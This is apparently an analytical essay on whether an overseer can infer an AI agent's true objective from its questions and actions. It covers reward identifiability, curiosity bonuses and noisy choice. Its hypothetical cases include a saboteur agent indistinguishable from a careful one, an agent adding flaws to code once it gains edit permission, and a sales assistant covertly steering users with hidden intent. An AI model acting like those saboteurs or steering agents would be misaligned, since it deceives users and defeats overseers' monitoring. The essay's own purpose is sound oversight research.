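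Perhaps a more natural saboteur would want the opposite of what the careful agent wants, with −1 for releasing a sound update, +4 for releasing a flawed one and 0 for holding. With only two actions, this agent also asks the same questions as the careful one, because its objective is the reversed objective plus −1 if the update is sound or +4 if it is flawed, whatever the agent does.

Adding a third action can distinguish the careful objective from its opposite. Suppose the agent can also release an update to a few users first, for which the careful objective gives 0.5 if the update is sound and −1 if it is flawed. The probability of a flaw, x, is 0.3, and a question would move it to 0.2 or 0.4 with equal chances. The careful agent would make the small release at 0.2 and hold the update at 0.4, so the question is worth 0.05 to it. The question is worth nothing to an agent with exactly opposite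 payoffs, because releasing to everyone is at least as good as any other action after either answer. An agent with the careful payoffs reassigned among the three actions would still value the question at 0.05.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a related ambiguity in human behaviour. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions. Someone who successfully maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite reward function and minimises it. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because the two are about equally simple. An overseer might reasonably assume that an AI does not minimise its own utility, but this assumption cannot separate careful from reversed agents by their questions, because the reversed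 agent maximises its utility just as competently.

### Asking a user what she wants

An assistant may ask a user about her preferences in order to serve her or to steer her. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant designed to serve the user. It keeps a weighted set of guesses about what she wants, simulates her answers to a possible question and estimates how well it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected result, minus the burden on her of reading and replying, is better than that of acting immediately. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of their preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes a similar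 rule, under which the agent asks the question with the highest net value, provided that value is positive.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant shares the user's reward function by design. The calculation would work equally well with a seller's. Suppose a user wants a laptop and cares most about either price or battery life. Compare an assistant that wants her to get the right laptop with one that wants to sell her a sponsored model:

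| Action | Serving: she cares about price | Serving: she cares about battery | Steering: she cares about price | Steering: she cares about battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the best cheap laptop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend the laptop with the best battery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitch the sponsored laptop as a bargain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pitch the sponsored laptop on its battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

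The steering objective has the same payoffs as the serving objective but assigns them to different actions. If y is the probability that she cares most about price, both assistants have the value function max(y, 1 − y). At y = 0.5, both would gain 0.5 from asking her what matters most, and they would gain equally from any other question too. The overseer could not tell from the questions alone which assistant was talking to her.

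Marketing systems already use questions in this way. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one that asks home buyers to rate the importance of various features from 1 to 5. A language model then chooses which of their preferred features to emphasise in its sales text. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning what individual users want, but warns that this also teaches a model which arguments and emotional appeals would work best on them.

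In practice, a steering assistant may gain less from such questions than a serving one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that information about the user made models somewhat more persuasive in tests of political persuasion, but model size and later training mattered much more. Suppose the laptop pitch succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it matches what the user cares about and 50 per cent of the time when it doesn't. At y = 0.5, the steering assistant gains only 0.05 from a perfect answer. It would still rank all questions as the serving assistant does, but would give up only a tenth as much to ask any of them. An overseer could use that difference only if they knew how much a sale, or a satisfied user, is worth to the assistant.

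### Preferences about things the agent cannot yet affect

The bonus of 10 for sound updates looked harmless because the agent could not affect whether an update was sound. Suppose instead that the agent gets 10 whenever an update is flawed, on top of the careful payoffs. If it can only test, release or hold, it asks the same questions as a careful agent and then takes the same actions.

If someone then gives the agent permission to edit the code, it would get 10 for adding a flaw to a sound update and holding it, compared with 1 for releasing the update. A careful agent would get nothing for adding the flaw and would lose the 1. A payoff that did not depend on the agent's action now does. The agent's earlier questions and actions would not have warned the overseer of this unless the agent had foreseen the permission and started to prepare for it.

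*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming that a model of the world guides what it does. The release agent's new permission creates a new environment in this sense, so an overseer should not rely on the old record, however long, to predict how the agent will use the permission.

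### How much the agent cares

The overseer also cannot tell from rankings how strongly the agent cares about the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity about scale as unproblematic, since multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the order of preferences. That is right if the multiplication applies to everything the agent cares about, but an overseer usually sees only part of the objective, and the size of that part relative to the rest can matter a great deal.

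Suppose the agent is also averse to breaking rules, so that breaking one lowers its payoff by 2. If someone then forbids the test that is worth 0.25 to a careful agent, the agent obeys. An agent with the same aversion but payoffs for updates ten times larger would value the test at 2.5 and run it anyway, even though the two agents would have ranked all the permitted tests identically.

Whitmeyer's utility differences would settle this, but the overseer can't measure utility directly. The overseer can see that the agent will spend, say, up to 25 minutes on a test. This fits an agent that has the careful payoffs and values a minute at 0.01, but also one that has payoffs ten times larger and values a minute at 0.1. The overseer learns how much the agent cares about updates compared with time, but not how either compares with obeying a rule.

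### Waiting for the agent to act

Careful and reversed agents act differently once they have the answers. If the overseer knows what the agent believes and can assume that it chooses well by its own standards, a single decision is enough to tell them apart. But the overseer gets this evidence only once the agent has acted. In the example at x = 0.4, half of all updates pass. The reversed agent reveals itself either by holding a first update that passed and is probably sound, which does little harm, or by releasing one that failed and has a 70 per cent chance of being flawed.

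The overseer can reduce this risk by making the agent propose each action and wait for approval. A reviewer who sees a proposal to release an update that has just failed its test can reject it. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a harmful action, which is much harder when the action is giving advice.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine placed these near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them, 61.2 per cent did, and only 22.3 per cent of those users reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told it to hide its intent, 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book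 and 14.6 per cent noticed a bias. These users had read every recommendation, which should have revealed the chatbot's aim. An overseer with the logs and the list of sponsored books could have compared the recommendations with what each user had asked for.

Even a long run of good actions is evidence only about decisions of the same kind. An agent might have the careful objective for ordinary updates and the reversed one for security patches. Its record on ordinary updates would be flawless, and it would run the same tests on the first security patch as a careful agent would.

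## Extending the analysis to exploration over many steps

An agent that can run several tests, read files between them and delay its decision leaves a longer record than one that asks a single question. The longer record helps the overseer, but over many steps objectives can also differ in new ways that don't affect behaviour. The agent may act the same way whether a reward arrives earlier or later in the same course of action, or depends on a test's result.

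### Moving reward between steps and between results

Suppose the release agent has an update with x = 0.4. It can act at once, or first run the earlier test that moves x to 0.1 or 0.7 with equal chances, which now lowers its payoff by 0.1 and takes one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the careful objective and two altered versions of it lead to the same behaviour:

| Step | Careful objective | After potential shaping | After redistribution as well |
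|---|---|---|---|
| Test, and the update passes | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Test, and the test flags the update | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.125 |
| Release after a pass | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold after a pass | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Release after a flag | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Hold after a flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without testing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hold without testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the careful objective, testing an update, then releasing it if it passes and holding it if it doesn't, is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0) = 0.125. Holding at once is worth 0 and releasing at once is worth −1, so the agent tests first and follows the result.

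Potential shaping produces the middle column of rewards. It gives every state s a score, Φ(s), and adds the discounted change in the score to each reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, on which the reward may now depend. In the table, the state "passed" has a score of 0.5 and every other state has a score of 0. A pass gives the agent an extra 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its next action, whatever it is, earns 0.5 less. Discounted to the time of the test, that loss is also 0.45, so the two cancel. Over a longer sequence, the later scores cancel in the same way, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the score of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change.

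The last column adds redistribution over next states, which changes how the reward depends on the result of an action without changing the average reward. Since a pass and a flag are equally likely, rewards of 0.35 and −0.1 average 0.125, the same as giving 0.125 for both.

The agent in the last column gets 0.125 for every test and nothing for releasing an update that passed. It loses 0.5 if it holds such an update and 2.5 if it releases a flagged one, so it does everything that the careful agent does. Someone who saw only that column might think that the agent enjoyed testing and had no interest in good releases.

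### Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

The main theorems of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) specify exactly which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. One theorem covers Boltzmann-rational agents, which sometimes choose badly but make large mistakes less often than small ones. Such an agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(λQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. The agent's behaviour identifies its reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

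For example, a careful agent with λ = 4 starts by testing 61.8 per cent of the time, holding 37.5 per cent and releasing 0.7 per cent. The logarithm of 61.8/37.5 is 0.5, and dividing by λ shows that the Q value of testing is 0.125 higher than that of holding. An overseer who knows λ can find every such difference within a state. One number per state remains unknown, because adding the same amount to all of a state's Q values does not change the probabilities. That number corresponds to the score in potential shaping. Once the overseer has picked a number for each state, Bellman's equation gives the average reward for each action. It does not give the split of that average among the possible next states, so redistribution can change the split without changing the average.

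An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less about its objective. At x = 0.4, a bold agent expects 0.26 from testing, 0.2 from releasing without testing and 0 from holding. If it always picks the best action, it tests, releases after a pass and holds after a flag, just as the careful agent does. But with λ = 4, the bold agent releases without testing 37 per cent of the time, and the careful agent less than 1 per cent.

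Skalse and colleagues also describe the wider class of rewards that optimal behaviour leaves open. Choose any new value Ψ(s) for each state. A new reward r′ then has the same optimal actions if

the expected value of [r′(s, a, s′) + βΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and only for those. The others may fall short by any amount, so the penalty for releasing a flagged update could be a hundredth or a million. The theorem assumes that an agent with several equally good actions takes each of them some of the time. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would have the agent release some flagged updates and hold some sound ones.

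These results assume that the overseer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches, but a log covers only what happened. This makes little difference for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which eventually tries everything, so only the rewards in states it cannot reach remain undetermined. An optimal agent may avoid many states it could reach, and the only constraint on the rewards there is that they must not make going there worthwhile. The log of an agent that has always been monitored is therefore a poor guide to what it would do unmonitored.

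The theorems also assume that the overseer has unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent makes mistakes, which may not be true. They do distinguish the careful objective from the reversed one, because they use the agent's actions as well as its questions.

### Other discount rules, worst cases and larger state spaces

The three rewards in the table are equivalent only at the discount factor they were built for. With β = 0.3, testing is worth −0.1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.025 under the careful objective, so a careful agent holds without testing. Under the reward in the last column, testing is still worth 0.125, so the agent runs the test.

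Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that this problem is general. Psychologists often find that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of β^t. Such people can change their minds just because time passes. In one example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

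Such a person's behavior depends on how they deal with the change. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises anyway, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees going home and so never buys it. An overseer might likewise see an AI agent set up a long test and then abandon it, and wrongly conclude that the agent had only wanted to look careful.

Skalse and Abate prove that noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents reveal their reward up to a form of potential shaping adapted to the discount rule, provided that the task always ends within some number of steps. They also prove that, in nearly all such tasks, if two discount rules give the next step different weights relative to the present, then for any reward there is another that predicts the same behaviour under the first rule but different behaviour under the second. An overseer who has inferred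 a reward from an agent's behaviour therefore can't rely on it to predict what a more patient agent with the same objective would do.

One response is to plan for the worst case among all the rewards that fit the evidence, rather than look for a single reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated person, Alice, who prefers one way of driving down a road to another by 0.39. A program has to estimate that number from six pieces of evidence, such as demonstrations and comparisons. The rewards that fit the evidence put her preference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, limits the error to 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fits, as most methods do, could lead to an error of about 1.64. The range also includes zero, so the evidence does not establish which way of driving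 Alice prefers, and reporting only one reward would hide this.

Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states, but an agent's probability x can take any value between 0 and 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result for noisy agents to infinite state spaces when the task has a fixed number of steps. In their setting the reward depends only on the state and the action, so redistribution is not possible. They show that behaviour identifies the reward up to potential shaping and changes in cases with zero probability. For rewards built from a fixed list of features, they also show that the squared error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. This error excludes differences that leave behaviour unchanged, so more runs do not reduce those differences.

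### Making what the agent knows part of the state

The state space in their paper is general enough to include everything an agent has observed, although the paper is not about exploration. Including these observations in the state is the central idea of a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which models an agent that does not know which environment it is in. Each state combines the agent's physical situation with the full history of what it has seen, done and received. The agent starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it from the history. Reading a file changes the release agent's history and may change nothing else. The best policy in this process is also the best way to explore, because it accounts for what the agent will learn and how the agent will use that information.

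*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. It can crawl to a nearby bush, which gives a reward of −5. There is a 10 per cent chance that eating at the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise the bush has no food. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed for ever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Going to the bush, trying it and coming back if it is empty is worth 600, so the caterpillar should explore even though it will probably find nothing.

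A caterpillar that ignored its own ability to learn would never leave the weed, because it would compare eating there forever, worth 420, with eating at the bush forever regardless of what it found there, worth 280. Lidayan and colleagues point out that many common learning algorithms act roughly as if their beliefs would never change. An overseer should therefore not assume that an agent that fails to explore has no use for the information.

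They divide the value of each state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical situation would be worth if it still had its original beliefs. The value of information is the rest, meaning the difference that the history makes:

V(situation, history) = V(situation, no history) + [V(situation, history) − V(situation, no history)]

A caterpillar at the bush that has not yet tried the food has a value of opportunity of 637. If it then finds the bush empty, its best plan is to return to the weed, which is worth 394. By this definition, the information is worth 394 − 637 = −243, even though knowing that the bush is empty saves the caterpillar from staying there. The figure is negative because the definition measures value after the answer arrives, and bad news lowers that value. The earlier sections average over the possible answers, so no question there has a negative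 value.

### Curiosity that has no effect on what an optimal agent does

Engineers often give learning agents an extra reward for finding things out, to encourage them to explore more. This bonus doesn't change which way of exploring is best if it takes the form of potential shaping on the history, where the potential depends on what the agent has observed as well as on where it is.

Suppose the score is 0 until the release agent has read a certain file and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus for the step on which it reads the file is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On each later step the score stays at 1, and the bonus is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Discounted to the moment of reading, the total is

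0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0

The agent receives a reward for reading the file, then a series of penalties that cancel it out. Reading the file later delays the reward and the penalties equally, so the total is still zero. Whether the agent reads the file therefore depends on whether the contents are worth the effort for some other reason.

Lidayan and colleagues prove this for any bounded score. They also prove that if a bonus on the history does not have this form, then in some environment it makes the agent explore in a way that scores worse on its original reward. An overseer therefore can't detect a bonus of the harmless form from an optimal agent's questions, but doesn't need to while the agent stays in the same process.

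The bonus for reading a file cancels out only if the task continues long enough for later deductions to offset it. If the task lasts ten steps and the agent reads the file on the first, only nine deductions follow, leaving 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it reads the file on the last step, it keeps the whole 0.9. An agent rewarded this way might look through irrelevant files just before finishing a task. Resetting the score to zero when the task ends removes the problem, because the last step then deducts the remainder.

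### Experiments with a slot machine and a car

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still help a program find it. Lidayan and colleagues first tested this on a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. One lever paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, but the agent did not know which was better. It had ten pulls per game, and an outer learning program adjusted its strategy over many games. The researchers measured regret, the expected payout lost by not always pulling the better lever. Regret is 0 for perfect play and 4 for pulling at random.

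Without a bonus, the outer program at first produced agents that tried both levers too often, and it corrected this only gradually. The researchers then scored each agent by how many times it had pulled whichever lever paid out first. A bonus based on this score, in potential form and with the score reset at the end of each game, lowered regret sooner and still led to the best strategy. When they instead gave the count itself as the bonus on each pull, the outer program settled on agents that stuck with the first winning lever whatever happened next. A random first pull has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the worse lever and paying out. An agent that then stays with that lever for nine more pulls loses 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 on average.

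The second experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car starts in a valley and must rock backwards and forwards to reach a flag on one of the hills. The car loses 1 on every step, and an attempt ends after 200 steps or when it reaches the flag. The researchers ran the learning program ten times with each kind of bonus:

| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Four times the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley | Went further early in training, then learned to avoid the flag |
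| The same distance used as a score, in potential form | Still allowed the best policy, but did not speed up learning |
| The greatest distance so far, smoothed and used as a score, in potential form | Explored further and learned to reach the flag sooner |

The first bonus let the car gain more reward by avoiding the flag. Whenever the car was more than 0.25 units from the bottom, the bonus exceeded the 1 that it lost on that step, and reaching the flag would have ended these gains. The second bonus took reward back each time the car rolled downhill, which it has to do to build up speed. The third bonus used the car's history, through the greatest distance it had reached so far, which does not fall when the car rolls back.

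The guarantee in this experiment is weaker than in the previous one. When a program learns from one attempt to the next and optimises each attempt separately, the bonus does not always cancel out within the attempt. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the program will still end up close to the best policy if the score has an upper limit and never falls during training. This is because such a score eventually almost stops rising, and then it can no longer make much difference.

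### The noisy television

The bonus does change behaviour if later deductions never cancel it. Suppose an agent gets 0.1 for each new observation, and a television shows a new random picture at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, as much as releasing a sound update, although the pictures have no bearing on any decision. In potential form, each new picture would give the agent an immediate bonus but reduce its reward at every later step, and these deductions would together cancel the bonus.

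Lidayan and colleagues built a small version with eight places in a row. The agent started at one end, the only real reward was at the other, and a television near the start switched the agent at random between two neighbouring places. The bonus was proportional to the error of a model that predicted where the agent would be next. The model soon learned to predict everything else, but it could only guess at the effect of the television. When the bonus was large enough to average 1 per step in front of the television, the agent reliably learned to watch it and got almost no real reward. They then replaced the bonus with two in potential form, one for reaching unfamiliar places and one for improving the model. With these, the agent found the real reward sooner than it did with no bonus.

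In another test, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. An agent with a bonus for varying its choices found that lever but kept pulling others as well. An overseer could see that it was still exploring after it had nothing useful left to find.

### Recognising curiosity in a record

That behaviour suggests a practical check. Suppose the agent can run the earlier test once, with a penalty of 0.01. That test could only move x from 0.3 to 0.25 or 0.35, and it is worthless to a careful agent. If the agent runs it, something in the overseer's account is wrong.

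The agent may be curious and get a reward of at least 0.01 from the answer itself. Or it may have an action that the overseer left out. If it can release the update to a few users first, with the same payoffs as before, it would do so when x is 0.25 and hold the update when x is 0.35. The test is then worth 0.0125, which exceeds its cost. Or the agent may be wrong about the test. If it thinks the result will move x to 0.1 or 0.5, it expects to gain 0.25.

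The agent's later behavior can help the overseer choose between these explanations. An agent with an unlisted action should sometimes use it and should ask mainly about things that affect that action. A mistaken agent should stop asking once it has seen how little it learns from the results. A curious agent may also seek answers on unrelated subjects. Depending on the bonus, it may stop when it can predict the answers, or it may never stop, as with the television.

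The overseer has to apply this test to the agent's whole plan, because several questions can be useful together even if none is useful alone. Suppose the agent can repeat the weak test, with independent results. One pass lowers x from 0.3 to 0.25 and a second lowers it to about 0.21, which is still too high for a careful agent to release. A third lowers it to about 0.17, and the agent releases. There is a 13 per cent chance of three passes in a row, so the option to release after them is worth about 0.021, ignoring discounting. If each test reduces the agent's payoff by 0.005 and the agent stops at the first flag, the expected reduction is less than 0.009. The agent therefore has a good reason to run the first test, even though no single result could change its action.

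### Moving an agent to a new task

The three rewards in the first table also stop being equivalent if the agent moves to a project where the test flags 90 per cent of updates. Suppose a pass still leaves x at 0.1 and a flag still leaves it at 0.7. An untested update now has x = 0.64. Under the careful objective, testing is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.055, so the agent holds the update without testing it. Potential shaping alone gives the same value, 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.055. But after redistribution, the agent still gets 0.125 for every test, so it keeps testing.

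Potential shaping preserves the best policy whatever the chances of each next state, provided that the discount factor stays the same. Redistribution preserves it only for the chances used to calculate the averages. Here the agent only wastes some tests, but other redistributions would do more harm. Suppose an agent gains 100 whenever a test flags an update and loses 100.2 whenever one passes. On the old project, where the two results are equally likely, the average is −0.1 and the agent behaves exactly like the careful one. On the new project, a test is worth about 80 on average, so the agent would give up a lot to run more of them. If it could edit the code, it would also have a strong reason to add flaws.

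Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributing a reward across next states can leave its averages unchanged in one environment while giving it any averages one likes in another. This holds for any reward and any two environments with the same states and actions, wherever their next-state probabilities differ. Watching a Boltzmann-rational agent in the first environment doesn't reveal which of these rewards it has, because its choices depend on the averages that the rewards share.

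The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. If an overseer has good reason to believe that the agent's reward depends only on its current state and action, the overseer can rule out redistribution, and this particular problem disappears. But an agent that cares about the results of its actions will often have a reward that also depends on the next state.

Moving an AI from a simulation to deployment changes its environment in this sense, even if the actions and instructions stay the same. A long record in the simulation may be enough to predict what the AI will do there. But to predict its behaviour after deployment, an overseer needs either an argument that rules out the troublesome rewards or records from environments where those rewards would have led to different choices.

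## Separating what an AI wants from what it believes and what questions cost it

So far the overseer has known x, the probability that the agent assigned to a flaw. A real overseer can log the tests and their results but can't directly observe the agent's initial belief. Without knowing that belief, the overseer may be unable to tell an agent that expects few flaws but minds them a lot from one that expects many but hardly minds them.

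### Beliefs and payoffs enter as products

Suppose answer k has probability p_k and moves the agent to the posterior x_k. Taking action a after that answer contributes p_k × [(1 − x_k) u(a, sound) + x_k u(a, flawed)] to the agent's expected payoff. By Bayes' rule, p_k x_k equals P(k | flawed) × x, and p_k (1 − x_k) equals P(k | sound) × (1 − x). The expected payoff from asking the question and then choosing well is therefore

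Σ_k max over a of [ P(k | sound) × (1 − x) u(a, sound) + P(k | flawed) × x u(a, flawed) ]

The prior and the utilities appear only as the products (1 − x) u(a, sound) and x u(a, flawed), both here and in the payoff from acting without asking. One agent can therefore have a higher x than another and still agree with it on the value of every question, if its payoffs are smaller in the flawed state and larger in the sound state by just enough to keep both products the same.

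Take the earlier test, which passes 75 per cent of sound updates and 12.5 per cent of flawed ones. Compare a careful agent at x = 0.4 with a pessimistic agent that thinks 80 per cent of updates are flawed:

| | Careful agent | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a flaw | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Payoff for releasing a sound update | +1 | +3 |
| Payoff for releasing a flawed update | −4 | −2 |
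| Product for the sound state | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Product for the flawed state | 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6 | 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 |
| Releases when x is below | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| x after a pass | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value of the test | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |

Both agents run the test at any price up to 0.25, release after a pass, and hold after a flag. An overseer can't tell them apart by waiting for them to act, as it could with the reversed agent, because the same products determine both their questions and their actions.

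The pessimistic agent's false belief had kept it cautious, so the difference matters once that belief is corrected. Suppose the agent learns that 40 per cent of updates are flawed. Releasing an untested update is then worth 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1 to it, so it releases updates that a careful agent would hold.

Evidence won't reveal the difference between the two agents if they agree on how reliable it is. Suppose both read a bug report that is twice as likely to appear when an update is flawed. The careful agent's x rises to 0.57 and the pessimistic agent's to 0.89, but the report multiplies both agents' products by the same factors, so they still make the same choices.

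### What the overseer can learn without the prior

When the prior is unknown, Whitmeyer describes each question by the probability of each answer in each state, instead of by the posteriors it leads to. For the release agent, this gives each answer a likelihood ratio, P(answer | flawed) / P(answer | sound), which is 1/6 for a pass and 3.5 for a flag. Both agents in the table release if the ratio is below 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 and hold if it is higher. An overseer can find that threshold by offering tests of varying reliability, without knowing either agent's prior.

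Whitmeyer proves that a finite list of rankings and measured utility differences can identify the value of every question to the agent, even when the observer does not know the prior. But for every prior that rules out neither state, some utility function fits the same list. In the example, a prior of x fits the list if the reward for releasing a sound update is 0.6/(1 − x) and the penalty for releasing a flawed one is 1.6/x. The penalty is then 24 times the reward at x = 0.1 but only two-thirds of it at x = 0.8.

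An overseer who only wants to predict which tests the agent will run next week may not need to choose among these pairs, because they all give the same prediction until something replaces the agent's prior or changes its payoffs in only one of the two states.

### Known costs rule out almost nothing in a single menu

If a careful agent at x = 0.4 skips the test, the overseer may have assumed the wrong objective or missed a cost above 0.25. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023) proved in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* that knowing the agent's exact information costs alone rules out very few explanations of its behaviour.

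In Lipnowski and Ravid's model, an agent chooses from a fixed menu of actions and can first acquire any signal about the state, with more informative signals costing at least as much as less informative ones. The agent subtracts this cost from its payoff. The analyst knows the whole cost function and sees how often the agent takes each action in each state, but knows nothing about the agent's utility. Lipnowski and Ravid show that any feasible pattern of choices is arbitrarily close to one that is optimal under some utility function. Therefore, no finite amount of data from that menu could contradict the assumed costs unless the agent did something those costs made impossible.

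If information were free, this could hold for a trivial reason, because an agent that is indifferent between all its actions may do anything. Lipnowski and Ravid therefore add conditions that rule out this explanation. More information must always cost strictly more, there must be at least as many states as actions, and the agent's choice of signals must be flexible enough. Even then, patterns that are uniquely optimal under some utility function come arbitrarily close to every feasible pattern.

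The most common cost function in this literature is mutual information, which makes the cost of a question proportional to how much its answer reduces the agent's uncertainty on average. Suppose that at x = 0.4 the release agent ends up releasing 75 per cent of sound updates and 12.5 per cent of flawed ones. At a cost of 1 per unit of information, this is optimal for an honest agent that gets 1.10 for releasing a sound update and −1.95 for releasing a flawed one. If the agent instead released 12.5 per cent of sound updates and 75 per cent of flawed ones, this would be optimal, at the same cost, for a saboteur that gets −1.44 for releasing a sound update and 1.61 for releasing a flawed one.

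The assumed costs affect which objective the overseer infers. If the cost is instead proportional to the average squared distance that an answer moves x, the first pattern implies a penalty 1.5 times the reward, compared with about 1.8 times under mutual information. If the agent could run only the one free test, the careful objective, with its penalty of 4, produces exactly the same pattern. So when an overseer doesn't know which tests the agent could have run, the inferred penalty mostly reflects an assumption about costs.

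### Comparing choices across menus

An overseer who knows the agent's costs can infer much more by seeing it choose from different sets of actions. Lipnowski and Ravid show that if the cost function meets some smoothness conditions, as mutual information does, choices from one menu often determine exactly what the agent would do in every smaller menu. The analyst uses these choices and the cost function to work out the utility function, up to a payoff that does not depend on the action, and then solves the agent's problem again with fewer actions.

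They also give a test of the cost function itself. In their example there are three equally likely states and three actions. In the first state, the agent takes action A a fifth of the time and B and C two-fifths of the time each. When C is unavailable, it takes A a third of the time and B two-thirds. Across all three states, the agent takes A and B equally often, whether or not C is available. Under mutual information costs, the ratio of A to B in each state should then stay the same when C is removed. In the first state the ratio is one to two both times, and the other comparisons also match, so the data fit mutual information costs. The analyst can run this test without knowing the payoffs or the cost per unit of information.

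The same data rule out a cost equal to the square of mutual information. Under that cost, the marginal cost of information rises with the amount the agent has already acquired. The agent acquires different amounts in the two menus, so its choices could not have kept the same ratio. In general, the analyst checks that certain differences add up to zero around each loop of actions and menus, as voltages do around a circuit.

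An overseer could run a similar check by sometimes withdrawing the option of a small release. But the method only predicts choices from smaller menus based on choices from larger ones. An overseer couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do with a new permission, such as editing code, because the agent's earlier choices contain no information about how it values the new action. The method also requires a cost function that covers everything the agent gives up, including any internal effort that isn't logged. Caplin and Dean's test instead starts with a stated utility function and unknown costs.

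### An irrational planner or an odd reward

All these methods assume that the agent pursues its objective competently. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption, and besides the reversed pair described earlier they found explanations that are even less helpful. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, since a planner can simply ignore the reward. Three such explanations of the release agent would be:

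- It has no preferences, and its planner always tests and follows the result.
- It gets a reward of 1 for each thing it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward.
- It gets −1 for each thing it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the smallest immediate reward.

Watching the agent in more environments does not rule out these explanations, because each can be extended to cover whatever the agent does there. If an assistant tried to serve such an agent without assuming anything about the agent's rationality, some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour would make the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss, whatever the assistant did.

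When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Given a program for any explanation that fits, we can run its planner on its reward to produce the agent's behaviour, then add a few lines to turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above. In any reasonable programming language, these three are therefore nearly as short as the shortest explanation that fits.

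A sensible explanation of human behaviour is probably longer, because it must specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates what these people wanted from how they went wrong has to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support their conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their proofs do cover some ways of repairing the rule, such as also counting a program's running time.

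Two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour may still recommend opposite things to someone who wants to satisfy them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts this with physics, where two theories can make identical predictions and it doesn't matter which we pick, because we can use either for prediction. The difference between preferences also matters to an overseer, since a competent saboteur and a muddled helper call for different responses.

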